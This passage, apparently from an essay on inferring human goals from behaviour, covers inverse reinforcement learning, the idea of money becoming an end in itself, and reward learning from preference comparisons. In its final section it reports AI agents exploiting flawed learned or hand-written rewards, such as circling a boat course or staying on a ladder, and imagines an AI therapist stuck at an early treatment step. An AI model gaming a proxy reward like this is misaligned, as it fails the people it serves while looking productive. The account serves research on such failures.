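The method also needs several tasks with known goals. With only one landing site, any key press would fit a player who expected it to lead straight there, so the researchers used nine. In a separate simulation, they compared their method with a program that inferred beliefs and rewards together. That program did better than chance but much worse than theirs, which learned the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards. An experimenter could similarly pay Mira for results in a series of laboratory tasks, as Smith paid his buyers, and measure how far she overrates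 her chances. To apply that measurement to the bookkeeping course, the experimenter would have to assume that she is equally optimistic outside the laboratory.

### People who plan badly

People can have accurate beliefs and still act against their goals. Steinhardt and Evans consider someone who has nine days to write a paper, a tedious task that takes only one day. The paper is worth slightly more if she finishes it early. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, yet many people who care about such a task leave it until the last day.

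One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present much more weight than even the near future. Suppose this woman values doing the work at −1 and later having the finished paper at 3, and she gives anything after today half weight. Writing the paper today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to her, while writing it tomorrow seems to be worth 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. She puts it off, and makes the same calculation every morning until the ninth day, when the only alternative is not to write it. She then writes it because 0.5 is better than the 0 she would get from not writing it.

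Steinhardt and Evans simulated two observers of such a person. One assumed that she was rational apart from random mistakes, and after six days it was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort it required. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because it now attributed the whole episode to random mistakes. The other observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care.

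Addiction is harder to allow for. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the danger or thinks he would start again anyway. An observer who wrongly supposes that he values smoking will still predict his behaviour correctly in many circumstances. Interrupting the behaviour, which helps to separate habits from final goals, would not help here, because he would buy more cigarettes if he ran out.

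Most people would still hesitate to say that he values smoking, because they know something about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans mention the possible remedy of giving more weight to choices that people make after thinking carefully, asking experts or trying out the options. They add that nobody has yet made this into a practical and safe method.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

An observer who knows about procrastination and addiction can look for them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how people plan.

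They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π

The observer wants to find the reward function R. To make his task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume he knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

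Any goal at all therefore fits Helen's saving, if we are free to choose the planner:

| What Helen wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To own a house | She does whatever best achieves her goal |
| Never to own a house | She does whatever worst achieves her goal |
| Nothing | She does exactly what Helen does, whatever her goal |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what Helen does | She takes the largest immediate reward |

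Watching Helen in new circumstances can't separate these explanations, because each predicts everything she would do anywhere. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity that remains when people choose perfectly, since an observer can remove much of that ambiguity by changing the surroundings. The problem also matters more to anyone who wants to help her. An assistant that mistook Marta for Iris could still book the right holiday, but one that accepted the second row of this table would try to keep Helen out of a house. Using an earlier result by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy such an assistant follows, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

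### Why simplicity doesn't help

The last three rows of the table look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, fails here, though it often makes learning possible despite similar results. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

An explanation of Helen's behaviour pairs a planner with a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces her behaviour and takes only a few extra lines of code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. The explanation on which she wants nothing consists of that description and a reward of zero, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The same is true of the explanation on which she wants to do whatever she does.

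The explanation that Helen hates houses is nearly as simple as the true one, however simple that is, because it adds only two minus signs to the program. One reverses the sign of every reward, and the other is in the planner, which reverses the signs back before doing what Helen's real planner does.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than the empty ones. It has to specify which of Helen's choices are mistakes and how serious each one is, and her behaviour alone doesn't settle this. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to state how much of each person's offer for the chocolate was due to those digits. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds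 after hearing an argument for the other side.

This last step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. If it is wrong, simplicity might rule out the explanation in which Helen wants nothing, but not the one in which she hates houses. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, so the argument requires a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't avoid the problem.

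### Replies to the theorem

People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem because people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include ideas about what counts as a reasonable way to act. On this view, an observer can infer goals, but his conclusions depend partly on his own assumptions.

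Some of the necessary assumptions are very weak. Helen saved less after the council began giving out houses, and we took this as evidence that she wanted a house. This inference assumes that she acts for her goals more often than against them. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and it is enough to rule out the possibility that she hates houses. But people who agree that the smoker generally pursues his goals can still disagree about whether smoking is one of them.

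Another reply is that people's apparent mistakes are the best choices they can make with limited time and memory. If so, an observer could work out how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult in practice. They also think it assumes that people want roughly what evolution selects for, an assumption they reject.

An observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with three kings and two tens. Her opponent could have only one hand that beats hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She can fold or call, and calling wins her the money if her hand is better. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with him and want to flatter him by letting him win, having taken his confidence as a sign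 that his hand is better.

The poker player's two possible goals are exact opposites in this situation, and both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from her opponent's behaviour. But we would have to know that a variable labelled "cards" represented the cards, and brains have no such labels. We could also watch her play when she knows what cards her opponent holds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work with a real person, but only because we already assume so much about how people think.

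### Small errors in the assumptions

An observer has to assume something about the agent's beliefs and rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a slightly wrong assumption can cause large errors in what the observer infers.

They begin with small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose Leila slightly prefers tea to coffee and would choose tea on about 501 mornings in a thousand, while her brother slightly prefers coffee and would choose tea on about 499. Over a thousand mornings, chance often changes such a count by 16 or more, so an observer could easily get their preferences the wrong way round. This would hardly matter if it affected only people who don't much care, but Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even if the observer considers only reward functions of a fixed overall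 size. A reward function can be large and still leave someone nearly indifferent if most of it cancels out, as Iris's enjoyment of payday does.

An error in the discount factor can also reverse the observer's conclusions. Suppose Marta's true discount factor is 0.91 but the observer assumes 0.9. Her behaviour fits rewards of 900 for getting paid, −100 for each day she keeps the wages and −990 for going on holiday, because working and then going on holiday is worth 900 − 0.9 × 990 = 9. At her true discount factor, the same rewards make that plan worth 900 − 0.91 × 990 = −0.9. An assistant that later learned the right discount factor but kept these rewards would tell her to turn down the job, although its true value to her is 9.1.

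An observer's mistakes about how the world works are just as dangerous. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes an agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One agent gains 1 for any of these moves. Another loses 1 for moving straight right and gains 2 for moving diagonally right, with the opposite rewards for moves to the left. A step to the right earns each agent 1 on average, so both step right. An observer who didn't know that the grid was slippery would conclude that both like moving straight right. But if the grid weren't slippery, the second agent would go left.

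If an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, even a large mistake about the parameter β is harmless. This parameter measures how reliably a person picks the better option. An observer who assumes that β is twice its real value will infer rewards half as large as the true ones, but they will still rank all the person's possible policies correctly.

As before, the alarming results are worst cases, and an observer may be able to avoid some of them by excluding far-fetched reward functions, such as the one on which Marta loses 990 by going on holiday. But he then has to assume that the true reward function isn't among those he excluded, and he can't check that assumption against the behaviour he is trying to explain.

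### Long plans and short records

An observer who judges models by how well they predict may choose a bad one over a good one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal could be right on all of them, but small errors about how she pursues it may make its predictions worse than the first model's.

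Suppose Helen saves for 99 months and buys a house in the hundredth. In one model, she likes saving, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each month's saving and 0.01 to the purchase. In another, she wants a house, but the model's estimate of her budget is slightly wrong, so it assigns a probability of 0.94 to what she does each month, including the purchase. The full record is about 1.8 times as likely under the first model. If the second model assigned 0.95 each month instead, the record would be more likely under that model. A small difference in accuracy over the first 99 months can therefore determine whether those months outweigh the one that reveals why she saved.

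Most real records are also much shorter. Internet companies have brief records of very many people, and rarely follow one person for years both online and offline. They may see a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she passes or the job she gets. Similarly, a shop may see a customer switch to cheaper food, but not the house she buys with her savings ten years later. An observer who relied on such records would tend to see the steps people take toward a goal but not the goal itself.

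Combining records from many people helps only partly. If the share of a bank's customers who are saving rises by 2 percentage points in a year, 2 percent of customers may have started saving, or 6 percent may have started while 4 percent stopped. At any one time, customers who behave differently may have different goals, or they may have reached different stages of the same plan.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of someone's behavior would reveal the goal, since someone who studies for an exam reads different pages from someone who reads for pleasure. They think this is reasonable but not certain. In language research, models that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better than models based on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to think the structure was real. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to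 predictions that seem closely tied to the goal. For Helen, that would mean judging each model mainly by its prediction for the hundredth month, but an observer who didn't yet suspect that she wanted a house wouldn't know to do so.

### Whether there is a final goal to find

So far we have assumed that a person's choices come from goals an observer could in principle discover. Samuelson defined preference as choice, which seemed to leave nothing behind the choices for an observer to discover. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that one can accept such a definition and still infer deeper attitudes from people's preferences.

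In her example, she drinks coffee at breakfast one day and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. A model with only two outcomes, "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", would make her choices look inconsistent. To make them consistent, the outcomes have to include the meeting, the caffeine, how much milk is left and anything else that could affect what she drinks.

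Thoma doubts that people have a separate attitude to every such combination. She finds it more plausible that they have a few general attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee and wanting to be calm, which somehow lead to a choice. She therefore proposes treating the detailed preferences as a summary of how someone chooses, and inferring the general attitudes from the pattern in them. The summary also works for people who choose out of habit or on impulse. But Thoma accepts that it must describe the options as the person believes them to be, so the observer still needs to know some of that person's beliefs.

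This seems to describe well what we have been doing with Helen. The pattern of her saving over many months and circumstances is evidence of her goals, though her decision to save a third of her salary in March is not itself one of them. Thoma's argument leaves open whether the pattern will be orderly enough to indicate any goals.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that these economists picture an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell, and assume that this agent has consistent preferences without explaining where those preferences come from.

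In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked at what price they would sell it back. The median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling, although both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money. People seem to mind losing a mug more than they enjoy gaining one. Even if we explain the difference this way and call it irrational, we still don't know whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. Similarly, workers who chose a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The experiment doesn't show which snack they "really" wanted.

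Infante and colleagues allow that some choices are plainly mistakes. If a customer buys energy from one company when others sell identical energy for less, we can reasonably assume she would rather have paid less. This case is easy because money is only a means and she gets the same energy whatever she pays. The mug case is harder because the observer has to work out how much a person wants the mug itself.

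If they are right, an observer who tries to correct for someone's biases may be looking for a reward function that doesn't exist. But a person can value things inconsistently and still have stable goals. Helen might refuse to buy a mug for 4 dollars, then refuse to sell the same mug for less than 7 once she owns it, and want a house just as much both times. Their examples count mainly against the idea that every want has an exact and settled value in money.

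Some people may have no settled ranking even of the things that matter most to them. Suppose Yusuf wants a higher salary so that his family will be secure, and shorter hours so that he can see his children. An observer can infer both wants from what he does, but if he has never had to choose between them, there may be no fact yet about how much pay he would give up for a free afternoon. If an employer asks him, he may work out an answer from other things he values, such as the kind of father he wants to be.

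## When money becomes an end in itself

Ruth likes having money and has no plans for it, but she may not always have been like that. Suppose she began saving at twenty because her parents had lost their home and she was afraid of losing hers. At sixty she owns her house and has a good pension, yet she still saves as much as ever and feels uneasy if she misses a month. An observer who correctly inferred her reason for saving at twenty could be wrong to assume she still saves for that reason.

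### Aristotle, Mill and the miser

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that wealth can't be the good that people seek, because it is only useful for getting something else. He knew that some people pile up money without limit, but he thought they had misunderstood what wealth is for. In the *Politics* he mentions King Midas, whose touch turned even his food to gold.

John Stuart Mill took a different view in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He was defending the claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, against the objection that some people also want virtue for its own sake. Mill replied that a means to happiness can become part of a person's happiness, using money as an example. People at first want money only for what it will buy, but the desire to have it often becomes stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing as the desires that money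 was meant to satisfy fade.

Aristotle and Mill may both be right, since Aristotle was mainly asking what is worth wanting and Mill was describing what people do want. Mill's question matters more to an observer, and his description suggests looking for people who still want money after they stop wanting the things it was for. This sign is imperfect, because someone like Agnes, who saves in case she needs care, may lose interest in clothes and travel as she gets older but have more reason to keep her money.

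The sociologist Georg Simmel discussed the same change in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). As Lea and Webley explain in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), Simmel thought people come to want money for itself because they can use it for so many things. He also warned against explaining a miser's pleasure by the goods his money could buy. The miser sees those goods only as a means to money, so an observer who explains his pleasure that way mistakes the means for the end.

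In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport named the general pattern "functional autonomy". A new motive grows out of an older one and then continues without it. If Ruth's saving has become autonomous, curing her fear of losing her home would not reduce it.

### How the change could happen

Money may become an end in itself through learned association. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that a token that regularly arrives with many different rewards becomes rewarding too, and that its appeal doesn't depend on lacking any particular one of them. A ten-dollar note, unlike a sandwich, is still appealing after lunch. Lea and Webley point out that a cognitive psychologist would still call the token a means, since people understand what they can get for it. Skinner's explanation doesn't require this understanding, so on his account money might stay attractive for a while after it stopped being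 useful.

Another possibility is that Ruth transfers a third of her salary on payday merely out of habit, like rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

Ruth may also be relying on an old estimate, since few people work out every month what a little more money would do for them. Suppose she has a rough sense that a month's savings are worth 10 to her. That was true when they protected her from losing her home, but they are now worth only 2. Whenever she spends a month's savings, she moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards the value she actually got. After one such purchase the estimate falls to 9.2, and after fourteen it is just below 4. But Ruth hardly ever spends her savings, so she has little chance to find out that she is overrating money, and her estimate stays close to 10.

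These explanations lead to different predictions:

| What Ruth's saving is now | The bank cancels her standing order by mistake | An adviser convinces her that more money would buy her almost nothing she wants |
|---|---|---|
| A new final goal | She sets it up again | She saves as before |
| A habit | She never gets round to it | She saves as before, until something interrupts her |
| A mistake about what money will do for her | She sets it up again | She saves less |

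In practice the rows may overlap. Ruth might agree with everything the adviser says and still feel uneasy about spending. If the unease fades after a year of spending more, it was probably left over from her old estimate. If it doesn't, that is good evidence that she now wants money for its own sake.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley ask why people want money so strongly when it has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for a special desire for it to have evolved. They compare two answers. According to Tool Theory, people want money only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for other things. According to Drug Theory, money also sets off some natural motive directly, without providing what that motive evolved to obtain. In the same way, saccharin tastes sweet but contains no sugar, and male grayling butterflies will pursue a cardboard disc as if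 it were a female. Lea and Webley think it takes both theories to explain how people behave towards money. They suggest that money may set off an instinct for trade and a child's liking for playing with small objects, though they admit this is speculative.

Some of Lea and Webley's evidence shows that money affects people in ways its usefulness doesn't explain, but an observer can learn little from it about final goals. In one study, people in Britain remembered old coins as larger than identical coins with new decimal names, after a decade of inflation had reduced the coins' value. This suggests that value affects memory, but not that anyone wanted the coins for their own sake. Young adults in Britain also thought it wrong to give their mothers money as a present, but found a book token much more acceptable, even though money can buy books and anything else. Lea and Webley argue that money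 would be the best present of all if it were only a tool. But people often want a present to show that they have thought about the recipient, and cash does this poorly.

Currencies that lose their value provide a better test of whether people want money for itself, because the money can no longer buy anything. Most people quickly lose interest in such money, as Tool Theory predicts. Lea and Webley mention anecdotes of people who keep it, but those people may want the banknotes as souvenirs.

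They also cite a brain-imaging study in which immediate money rewards activated areas associated with immediate reward. The money came as tokens for an online bookshop that took days to deliver, so people evidently responded to the tokens before they had any books. Like Iris's enjoyment of payday, such a pleasure may show up in a brain scan without changing what anyone does with money.

### Replies to Lea and Webley

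In one of several replies in the same journal, the philosopher Joseph Agassi argued that money stands for a range of options, and that most people want the options. This is a plausible reading of Ruth, who may have no plans because she likes being able to make them. If so, she would have no use for money in a place with nothing to buy, while a miser of Simmel's kind might still want it there.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie agreed that money has an emotional value beyond what it buys, but he saw no need to explain this by instincts about trade or play. He thought people need pleasures that don't come too easily, because pleasures they can have at will soon wear out. Money makes a good prize because it is hard to get, and its usefulness makes it more convincing than an arbitrary prize. Some of his acquaintances were tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the savings justified, just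 to feel they had won. Ainslie added that an income can become so predictable that it stops giving pleasure, although it buys as much as before. If so, a person who seems to love money may really love winning it. An observer could test this by checking whether she cares as much about a guaranteed pension as about a bonus of the same value.

Sanabria (2006) also rejected the appeal to instincts and thought that conditioning more clearly explained how evolution could lead to a desire for money. Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe attacked the contrast between tools and drugs, pointing out that people who crave food after missing a meal or two show brain activity like that of drug addicts waiting for their next dose. The hypothalamus, which monitors the body's energy, becomes more active after a 36-hour fast. If even food can act like a drug, being drug-like is a poor test for wants that have lost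 their purpose. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) makes a similar objection and adds that problem gamblers seem to literally resemble drug addicts.

Walsh (2006) objected that the two theories leave no room for someone who rationally values money as more than a tool. The person for whom having a year's wages in the bank is a large part of being independent seems to be an example. She doesn't plan to exchange the money for independence later, and she isn't mistaken about what it does for her.

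### Working for points

Experiments can show how quickly people begin to put a means ahead of its purpose. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), by Hsee and colleagues, a "medium" is something, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can trade for what they want. AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes one of their experiments, in which some students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the vanilla.

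Other students could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla but needed 100 for pistachio. The choice was still between six minutes of work for vanilla and seven for pistachio, but more than half now took the longer task and got pistachio. Anyone who saw only this second group would probably conclude that most students liked pistachio enough to work an extra minute for it.

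Hsee and colleagues say that points can create an illusion of advantage, because 100 points look better than 60, whatever they buy. Points can also hide that further work brings smaller and smaller rewards. Suppose that each hour of work earns 100 points, and that the first 100 points buy four cinema tickets but the next 100 buy only one. Someone who watches her points will think the second hour was as productive as the first. Points can also make a gamble look safe when someone is certain to get them but uncertain what they will buy.

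The students had no time to form a habit of collecting these points, and they traded them for ice cream, which someone who wanted points for their own sake would have been reluctant to do. The best explanation is that they made a mistake. They may also have assumed that a flavour that required 100 points must be better. An experimenter could test this by letting everyone with 100 points choose either flavour. Those who had only wanted more points would presumably take vanilla.

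The other three experiments in the paper found similar effects. Spiller and Ariely (2020) treat the effect as established and also cite a 2004 study by van Osselaer and others. This is encouraging, but an independent replication of the ice cream experiment would be stronger evidence.

### Earning more than one can eat

In 2013, Hsee and others studied people who keep earning after they have enough. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to say how much is enough, since people may be saving for an illness or for their heirs. *Overearning* (2013) removes these reasons to save by making the earnings useless after a few minutes.

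According to the method description that Bownds (2013) quotes, each person sat at a computer with a headset for two five-minute phases. In the first phase, people could relax and listen to music, or press a key to hear an unpleasant noise. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises and low earners got one for every 120. In the second phase, they could eat the chocolates but had to leave behind any they didn't eat.

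Hazlitt's *Why People Work For Rewards They’ll Never Get to Enjoy* reports that high earners earned 10.74 chocolates on average and ate 4.26. They listened to about 215 noises, when 85 would have earned them everything they ate. They had predicted they could eat 3.75, according to a summary posted online as *Mindless accumulation*, so they hadn't overestimated their appetites.

According to Hazlitt, the low earners earned slightly less than they could eat, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Retirement Game*, they earned more than they needed. Both groups apparently listened to about the same number of noises, and 215 noises would have earned a low earner fewer than two chocolates, which fits Hazlitt's version better.

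The researchers call this behaviour mindless accumulation and define it as working until one feels tired rather than until one has enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes another of their experiments, in which people earned a chocolate for every 10 noises they listened to. After 12 chocolates, some people learned that they couldn't earn any more, though they were free to go on listening. They listened to fewer noises than people without a limit and rated themselves as happier. This helps to rule out two other explanations, because people who enjoyed the work could have carried on, and the limit should have disappointed anyone who wanted a large pile of chocolates for its own sake.

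So these people had not acquired a new final goal. They seem to have brought a habit with them that was a mistake in this experiment but may be sensible in ordinary life, where people can keep what they don't use today. Prompting people to think about how they would use their earnings also reduced the overearning, as one would expect if they weren't thinking about it.

As Big Think notes, the groups were small and came from a narrow range of societies, and the researchers put control ahead of realism. *Mind over money* (2026) extends the work in three studies without repeating the original exactly. In the first, people overearned more after seeing cues related to money. In the second, such cues made people willing to spend more time on paid work, which led them to overearn more. In the third, the cues had less influence on people who had done an eight-minute mindfulness meditation, which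 is further evidence of inattention. But the studies used the same kind of artificial task, and unlike chocolates left on a table, savings left at death might have been needed for medical bills.

### Asking people why they want money

Earlier research had found that people who consider money more important tend to be less happy. Srivastava, Locke and Bartol (2001), in *Money and subjective well-being*, suspected that the link depended on why people wanted money. They developed a questionnaire about motives with 240 business students, checked with another 492 that the answers fell into the expected groups, and then compared motives with happiness in a further 266. They concluded that people's motives for wanting money explained the link.

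Their scale distinguishes ten motives, which later researchers have regrouped into three kinds, according to Manganelli and Forest (2020). *College students' motivations for money and subjective well-being* (2007) found that, among 157 business and psychology undergraduates, wanting to make money had no general connection with well-being, but wanting money in order to help others, feel secure or feel proud of oneself predicted greater well-being on some measures. Gardarsdóttir, Dittmar and Aspinall, in *It's not the money, it's the quest for a happier self*, proposed two further motives, success and the hope of becoming a happier person.

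This research shows that people who want money equally can want it for different reasons, and that those reasons correlate with how they feel. But it is poor evidence about whether money has become anyone's final goal, because asking people why they want money prompts them to give a further reason. Ruth could say that her savings make her feel secure, which was her reason for saving at twenty, even if they now do nothing to protect her. Pride is harder to classify, because someone may be proud of what her savings let her do, or proud partly of having them. In the second case, money is at least a constitutive goal, and the things it could buy would not be a substitute.

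### Doing without terminal goals

If means can become ends gradually, there may be no clear line between the two. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the distinction itself is confused, and compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll are so important to plants that they hardly ever change, and other genes have evolved to fit in with them. They are hard to replace because they came first and so much now depends on them, not because evolution is trying to preserve chlorophyll. Calling them terminal and the other genes instrumental would still lead to some correct predictions.

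Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. Early wants lead people to adopt strategies, and these become fixed and lead to further strategies. Ruth's saving would then be a strategy that became fixed. He would describe an agent by which goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without putting any goal in a special class. He also criticizes a picture he associates with Bostrom, in which an agent first gathers resources and later uses them for what it really values. He thinks gathering resources also shapes what the agent values. People who plan to make money for thirty years and then enjoy it may find by the end that they want something else.

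In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that instrumental goals depend on beliefs, and that a goal based on a false belief is itself mistaken, as when someone eats spinach only because she wrongly thinks it is healthy. A terminal goal can't be mistaken in that way. Another thought Ngo's theory made false predictions, since people often do a job for years without growing to love it, and sometimes love an activity the first time they try it. A third objector described asking herself why she was doing something, then why she wanted that, until her only answer was that it was beautiful. She could often replace the intermediate steps without giving up her final goal.

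The objection about beliefs is the strongest, though Ngo's measure is still useful. Helen stops saving when she hears that nobody can buy a house any more. Ruth might stop just as suddenly if she had a grandchild and wanted to spend money on him. Both goals are easy to displace, but Helen drops hers because of news about what money can do, whereas Ruth would drop hers only for something she wanted more. To tell whether a goal is final, an observer therefore has to know what displaced it as well as how easily it was displaced. Ngo's description fits better when Ruth accepts the adviser's argument but remains uneasy, because her saving is then neither plainly a means nor plainly an end.

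Another exchange concerned whether people should let their means turn into ends. One critic compared goals to an organization whose founders hire staff, who hire more staff. The founders usually dismiss people who stop being useful, but some become hard to remove and may eventually push the founders out. If a button could prevent this with no downside, the critic asked, shouldn't the founders press it? Someone else argued that every new goal competes with the existing ones. Ngo answered that a new goal isn't purely a loss to the old ones, just as a new employee isn't purely a loss to a company's existing staff, and that people can't create goals without giving them some independent influence. His critic replied that people can often plan directly for a goal without acquiring new ones, and asked why larger plans should be different.

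Ruth would have had good reason to press such a button at twenty, when she wanted her savings to keep her safe and had no wish to become attached to them. If she now wants money for its own sake at sixty, she may be glad she couldn't press it.

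## What happens when a machine takes means for ends

A machine that learns what people want from their choices can quickly mistake a means for an end. If it observes Helen saving rather than spending every month, it may infer that she wants savings for their own sake, and keep saving for her even after she has enough to buy the house she was saving for.

### Learning rewards from short clips

It is often hard to write down a reward function for what people want. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives chess as an exception. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and every other position scores 0, because a player cares about keeping her queen only as far as it helps her win. For most other tasks, researchers can show people pairs of short clips of an agent at work and ask which clip they prefer. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains the answers.

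The usual version of this method, which Paul Christiano and others popularized in 2017, assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip:

P(choosing clip A over clip B) = σ(reward in A − reward in B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two totals are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

But people also care about where a clip leads. Marklund and colleagues point out that someone choosing between two cars may think about how well each will age. They describe such a person as adding the value of the clip's final state to the rewards during the clip.

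Suppose Marta, who works only to pay for a holiday, compares two clips, each showing a single day. Both days start with her at home and contain nothing she enjoys, but she ends one with her wages and the other without them. Having the wages is worth 2 more to her than not having them, in the units of the formula, because of the holiday they will buy. The probability that she chooses the clip that ends with wages is therefore σ(2), or about 0.88. A program built on the assumption that she judges the clips by their contents alone can match this probability only by giving the state of having wages a reward 2 higher than the state of having none.

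Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose a person compares single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain. With unlimited data, the learned reward function is the person's value function plus a constant. Both steps start in the same state, so its reward cancels out, and the choice depends only on the value of the state each step reaches. Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value from them.

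Iris's enjoyment of payday didn't change her choices, because she lost as much enjoyment when she spent the money. The program's mistake isn't cancelled out in this way, because an agent that follows the learned reward function is rewarded for its wages every day it keeps them.

### Three states

Marklund and colleagues, in the March 2026 AAAI proceedings, use a three-state world to show how much harm a small mistake can do. The agent spends most of its time in a "common state" with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the "instrumental goal", which has a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. The agent's task is to maximize its average reward per step.

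Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two states. It earns 99 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 a step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 a step, and no policy does worse.

Now suppose the agent has a proxy reward function, an estimate that it uses in place of the true one. The proxy gives the correct reward for two of the states but gives the instrumental goal a reward of x instead of −1. Under the proxy, going round earns (x + 100) / 102 per step and staying earns x, so staying is better once x exceeds 100/101 (just above 0.99). The table shows what happens when x is 1.

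| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

A proxy that values the means at a hundredth of the end is therefore enough to produce the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues call this kind of mistake conflation. They say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its units and an added constant, it equals

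(1 − β) × reward + β × value

With the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99. The two are close because the instrumental goal is only one step from the large reward. As a result, any β above about 2 percent makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal. If the agent treats value entirely as reward, as it would after learning from single steps, it gets stuck whenever M is more than about 1.01. Reaching the terminal goal carries a penalty of only 1, so the agent gets stuck in almost every case where that goal is worth reaching.

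### Where small mistakes matter

The example is fragile because the agent can't visit the high-reward state often and because it can easily stay in a state that has a high value but a reward well below average.

Helen may buy only one house in her life, but she can go without things every month to save for it. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of her goals might run her finances just as she would, showing no sign of the mistake, until she had enough for the deposit, and then keep saving.

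The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments with these two features, but leave the proof to later work. They also doubt that real learned rewards are the exact mixtures of reward and value that their definition requires.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) is the source of Marklund and colleagues' main real example. It trained agents with reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward function gave it credit for being close to the key. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped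 at him and missed, so its reward function may also have given credit for nearly catching him, which would be a different mistake from taking a means for an end.

People who write reward functions by hand can make the same error, as Randløv and Alstrøm did with their circling bicycle. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a similar case in 2016, in which an agent in a boat race got rewards for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets without finishing a lap.

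Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting such mistakes only when people had stopped giving new feedback, which they did by comparing clips of the agent's behavior. Van Roy similarly suggests that King Midas might have been saved if the genie had asked whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too.

New feedback helps only if people notice that something is wrong. Anyone can see that a character on a ladder is stuck, but Marklund and colleagues also imagine a less obvious failure, by an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, a patient who washes his hands compulsively first waits a minute before washing, then gradually waits longer. An AI therapist that mistook the short wait for the goal might ask for the same wait in every session. It would also get no further reward from a patient who was cured and stopped coming. Each session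 might look reasonable to someone who read only that transcript.

### Fitting reward and value separately

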